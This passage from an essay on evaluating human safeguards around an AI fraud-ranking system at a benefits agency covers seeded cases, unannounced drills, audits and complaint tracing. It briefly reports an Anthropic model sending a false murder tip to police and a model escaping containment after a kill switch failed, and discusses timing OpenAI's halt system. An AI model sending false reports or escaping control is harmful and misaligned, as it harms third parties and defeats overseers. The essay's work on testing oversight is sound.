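Airport security offers a precedent. Software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It displays a message that the threat was false if the screener flags the bag, and records a miss if the screener lets it through. Managers can then estimate how often screeners catch weapons, even though real ones are rare.

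At the benefits agency, the evaluator could take old claims that wage records have shown to be honest, change the identifying details, and enter them under fictitious names with high fraud scores. Suppose the evaluator adds 60 of these over three months and caseworkers clear only three. The estimated catch rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to reject the idea that review catches most errors.

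Some seeded claims should be fraudulent, because otherwise caseworkers could score perfectly by clearing everyone. Using both fraudulent and legitimate claims also lets evaluators measure the shares of justified and unjustified overrides, which the overall override rate doesn't show.

Seeding works less well when real errors are rare. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the evaluator plants errors in one case in 20, staff will meet errors about 50 times as often as usual and may become more alert. The measured catch rate would then be too high. Fictitious claimants may also look odd because they have no history with the agency. The evaluator can check for this by asking caseworkers afterwards which claims they suspected were fictitious.

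There are ethical limits as well:

- The evaluator should never plant an error in a real claimant's file, because a missed one could stop that person's money.
- Somebody who knows which cases are false must be able to remove them before they trigger a letter, a visit or a report to another organisation. The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows how a fictitious case can end up with people who never agreed to take part.
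- Seeded cases use time that real claimants need. At 15 minutes each, 60 of them take 15 hours.
- Staff should know that the agency uses seeded cases, though not which ones they are, and managers should not punish individuals for misses that a three-minute review made likely.

In some settings even this is too risky. A fictitious report of child abuse could delay the response to a real one, so a child-welfare office would do better to have staff decide old cases again outside the live queue. That is safer but less realistic, because the staff know it is an exercise.

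### Timing an emergency

Some safeguards matter only in an emergency, so ordinary files contain little evidence about them. If the agency claims that it can stop the ranking when something goes wrong, the evaluator can test this by arranging an unannounced drill with the director's permission.

On an ordinary working day, the duty manager receives a credible report that the ranking is treating seasonal wages as undeclared income. The evaluator records when the manager reads it, when someone with authority decides to stop the ranking, when the scores stop, and when staff are ready to release the payments on hold. The drill is unannounced because an announced one would show only whether the procedure can work when everybody is prepared. The director can call it off at any point.

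An AI company's claims could be timed in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt model output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This claim is unusually testable, but the 35 seconds start at the decision, not at the alert. If an alert went unread for six hours and managers then took two hours to decide, the model could run for more than eight hours after the alert even if the claim were true. A useful drill would time how long it takes to read the alert, make the decision, and halt the model.

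OpenAI also says that it built the system to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. Testing this would take a separate drill in which engineers switch Control Room off. Neither drill would test how quickly OpenAI can stop a model that customers are using, because the claim covers research work.

Such claims are worth testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch at OpenAI failed.

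Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability. Five successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the same 95% confidence. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/*n* rule is inaccurate for so few trials.) But a single failed drill can reveal a specific fault, such as a password that only one person has and that nobody can get while that person is on holiday.

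### A report for one date or for a whole period

Accountants already distinguish between having a control and operating it. In the United States, many cloud providers and other companies that handle clients' data hire an accounting firm to produce a SOC 2 report on their controls in areas such as security and privacy. There are two types of report, and the table shows hypothetical findings from applying each approach to the benefits agency.

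| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | One date | A period, often six to 12 months |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the controls were in place and suitably designed | Also whether they operated effectively throughout the period |
| Evidence at the benefits agency | The written procedure and a demonstration in early January | Logs, minutes and sampled files from January to June |
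| Likely finding | No serious problem | Reviews fell to three minutes, and four of six monthly meetings did not happen |

The agency could truthfully say that it had "passed an audit" after the first kind of report, so a council should ask which period the auditor covered. Even the second kind has a narrow purpose. The organisation's own managers describe the system that the auditor examines, and the report normally goes to customers, not the public. A clean Type II report on the software company would show that its controls over data had worked, but not whether a claimant could recover money after a false alarm. The requirement for evidence from a whole period is worth borrowing.

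In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditing had spread through British public life faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors often checked an organisation's own control systems instead of the quality of its work, and organisations learned to produce whatever auditors could check. As a result, audits could reassure people but give them little knowledge of the work itself.

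This could easily happen at the benefits agency. If the evaluator counts completed review forms, managers will make sure caseworkers complete them, perhaps leaving less time for the reviews themselves. Professional judgement may suffer too, because an experienced caseworker's doubt about a claim is harder to record than a ticked box. Kim and colleagues raise a related worry that companies will use assessments for "performative compliance".

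Power's criticism is a good reason to rely on seeded cases and traced complaints, which depend less on what staff write about their own work. Evaluators still need records, because without minutes and logs nobody could have established that the agency skipped four meetings or that the ranking's fault was known in January. The evaluator can limit the burden by using records the agency already keeps and by recommending that it drop any form nobody reads.

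### Who pays the evaluator

Kim and colleagues propose evaluation by people outside the team that builds and runs the system. This reduces conflicts of interest but does not remove them, because an outsider chosen and paid by the organisation may want to be hired again. Their own research had funding from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful. Normally, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers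 assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a caseworker's review. But a city could copy the arrangement without much difficulty. The city's audit office could collect a fee from every agency that uses AI, choose the evaluators, and send a second evaluator to recheck a few files and seeded cases from each evaluation.

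Organisations may refuse to let evaluators in, however the evaluators are paid. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues could not imagine any organisation they had worked with accepting outside assurance, arguing that internal teams know the business better. Private firms may well refuse, but a city council can make access a condition of an agency's budget, and the agency can require it in its contract with the software company.

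### Whether review made a difference

The evaluator also has to measure how human review affects decisions. Model testers usually measure only the model's accuracy, but *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of a model and its human reviewers together. The method comes from Scale AI, which provides data and evaluation services for AI.

In their trial, AI agents answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident they were. The method accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the others to a clinician. Then:

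Reliability = *c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*h*

Here *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end with a correct answer.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half of the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it, so that a lucky choice could not inflate the result. On the first half, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without clinician review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify for a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

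The method also accounts for chance by requiring the lower confidence limit to reach the target. One system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% on the second half of the cases, which is above the target, but it did not qualify because its lower confidence limit was only 72.5%.

However, nobody reviewed the cases in this trial. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that the success rate of human review, *h*, would be 90%. An organisation using the method can measure *h* itself. The method also reports the lowest *h* at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital would still have to find out whether its own reviewers meet that minimum.

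Even a measured *h* can mislead. At the benefits agency, about 700 of the 1,000 flagged claims were fraudulent, and caseworkers upheld the flag on all of them. They also cleared ten of the roughly 300 honest claims. About 71% of reviewed claims therefore ended correctly, but a caseworker who upheld every flag without looking would have scored 70%. The evaluator should also report the share of errors that reviewers caught, which was about 3%.

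To find out whether longer reviews would help, the agency could randomly assign 200 flagged claims to a full 15-minute review and another 200 to the usual three minutes. Experienced caseworkers who do not know which group a claim was in would then decide all 400 again. If the longer reviews left far fewer honest claimants without money, the evaluator could attribute the difference to the extra time and not to a change in who applied.

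### Following complaints to the end

An engineer can study a model's error and run the same input again, but a claimant whose claim is wrongly put on hold has to persuade somebody to act. The evaluator can find out how well the complaints process works by following a random sample of complaints from the day they arrive.

The sample should come from telephone and postal records, because the complaints log will not include complaints that staff lost. For example, a sample of 40 complaints about seasonal wages might produce the following results.

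| Stage | Complaints that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agency received the complaint | 40 |
| Staff logged it | 36 |
| Somebody with power to release the payment read it | 30 |
| The agency reversed its decision | 24 |
| The claimant received the money | 21 |
| Staff reported the cause to the monthly meeting | 2 |
| The software company changed the ranking | 0 |

The agency could report that it repaid 88% of the claimants whose decisions it reversed (21 of 24), although only 53% of those who complained got their money (21 of 40). Neither figure quite measures redress, because some of the 40 may not have been entitled to the payment. The evaluator has to decide the claims again to find out how many were.

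The last two rows are about correcting errors beyond the individual case. Twenty-four people proved that the ranking had misread their wages, but it continued to misread other people's. A good appeals office can hide this problem because each successful claimant is satisfied.

Complaints also leave out the roughly 90 honest claimants who lost money without appealing, perhaps because they did not understand the letter or thought they had no chance. The evaluator should add a random sample of withheld payments that led to no complaint, and talk to some of the claimants. Kim and colleagues interviewed nobody from affected communities in their two trials, and one person who used the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. The evaluator will therefore have to ask claimants about the letter and the missing money rather than about "model governance".

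### What it costs

If checking a file takes half an hour, preparing a seeded case an hour and tracing a complaint four hours, then 60 files, 60 seeded cases and 40 complaints take 250 hours. That is nearly seven weeks of work for one person, not counting interviews or drills. By comparison, an engineer might rerun a finished model test in an afternoon.

Kim and colleagues' interviewees suggested reserving full assessments for high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they know little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. Kim and colleagues suggest that early assessment may offer the best value when money is short. The document-tagging tool supports this, because an early assessment might have saved the cost of building it. Leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show they were doing something with AI, without properly consulting its intended users, and the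 firm never put it into service.

But an early assessment cannot test how safeguards work in practice, because they are not yet in use. For a system that already affects people's income, it would be better to examine a few safeguards thoroughly than to read the documents for all of them. At the benefits agency, the review before a hold and the route to repayment should come first, because a claimant suffers directly if either fails. Evaluators can also reduce the work by accepting less precision. Halving the upper limit from 5% to 2.5% takes twice as many clean files, and the council may not need the extra certainty to decide that three-minute reviews must end.

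### Reporting to someone who can act

A developer can often fix a fault that a model test reveals, but the faults in the fraud checks need fixes from different people. The director can hire caseworkers, the software company can change the ranking, and only the council can pay for a larger appeals office. Each finding should therefore name the person who can act on it and set a date for their reply. Before starting, the evaluator should also settle who can edit or block the published version, because AI companies and their evaluators have disputed this.

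A single overall grade can hide a fatal weakness. Kim and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this because it rates many aspects of a system on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", weights the categories equally and gives the system one of four overall grades. One of these overall grades is valuable because it records that the evaluator did not have enough access to judge, so an organisation that refuses to open its files still gets a visible result.

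The trials provide little evidence of how well the grades work. Kim and colleagues interviewed people about the two systems but collected no data on the systems' outcomes. Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation, and most thought the method would be usable, although one found it too general. Nobody has yet shown that organisations improve after such an assessment.

One way to keep good results from hiding a fatal weakness is to set minimum conditions that those results cannot offset. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this by failing any algorithm that had a high risk on an important element. Chatrath and colleagues' method similarly lets an organisation set a separate limit on severe failures. For the fraud checks, the conditions might be that a person can stop the ranking and that a claimant can recover money. The evaluator should still publish the result for each safeguard, so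 that readers can tell whether a deployment failed because it lacked a password rule or because hundreds of families went unpaid.

### Going back

The evaluator should agree with the agency on a date for the next visit before leaving. If the agency promises to end three-minute reviews by September, the evaluator could return the following March and examine six months of new logs, because a new policy document would show only that the design had changed.

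The evaluator should return sooner after some changes. Chatrath and colleagues require a new run when the AI agent, its tools or the kind of case changes, but only a new calculation when the assumption about reviewers changes. That makes sense for testing the agent, but in an office the evaluator also has to measure the reviewers, so a hiring freeze should lead to new seeded cases even if the software has not changed.

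The second evaluation should use the same definitions and pass marks as the first, so that the results are comparable. It should use new files and new seeded cases, because caseworkers may remember the old ones. It should also test a few safeguards that the first evaluation did not, because the agency will probably have put most of its effort into those it expects the evaluator to check again.
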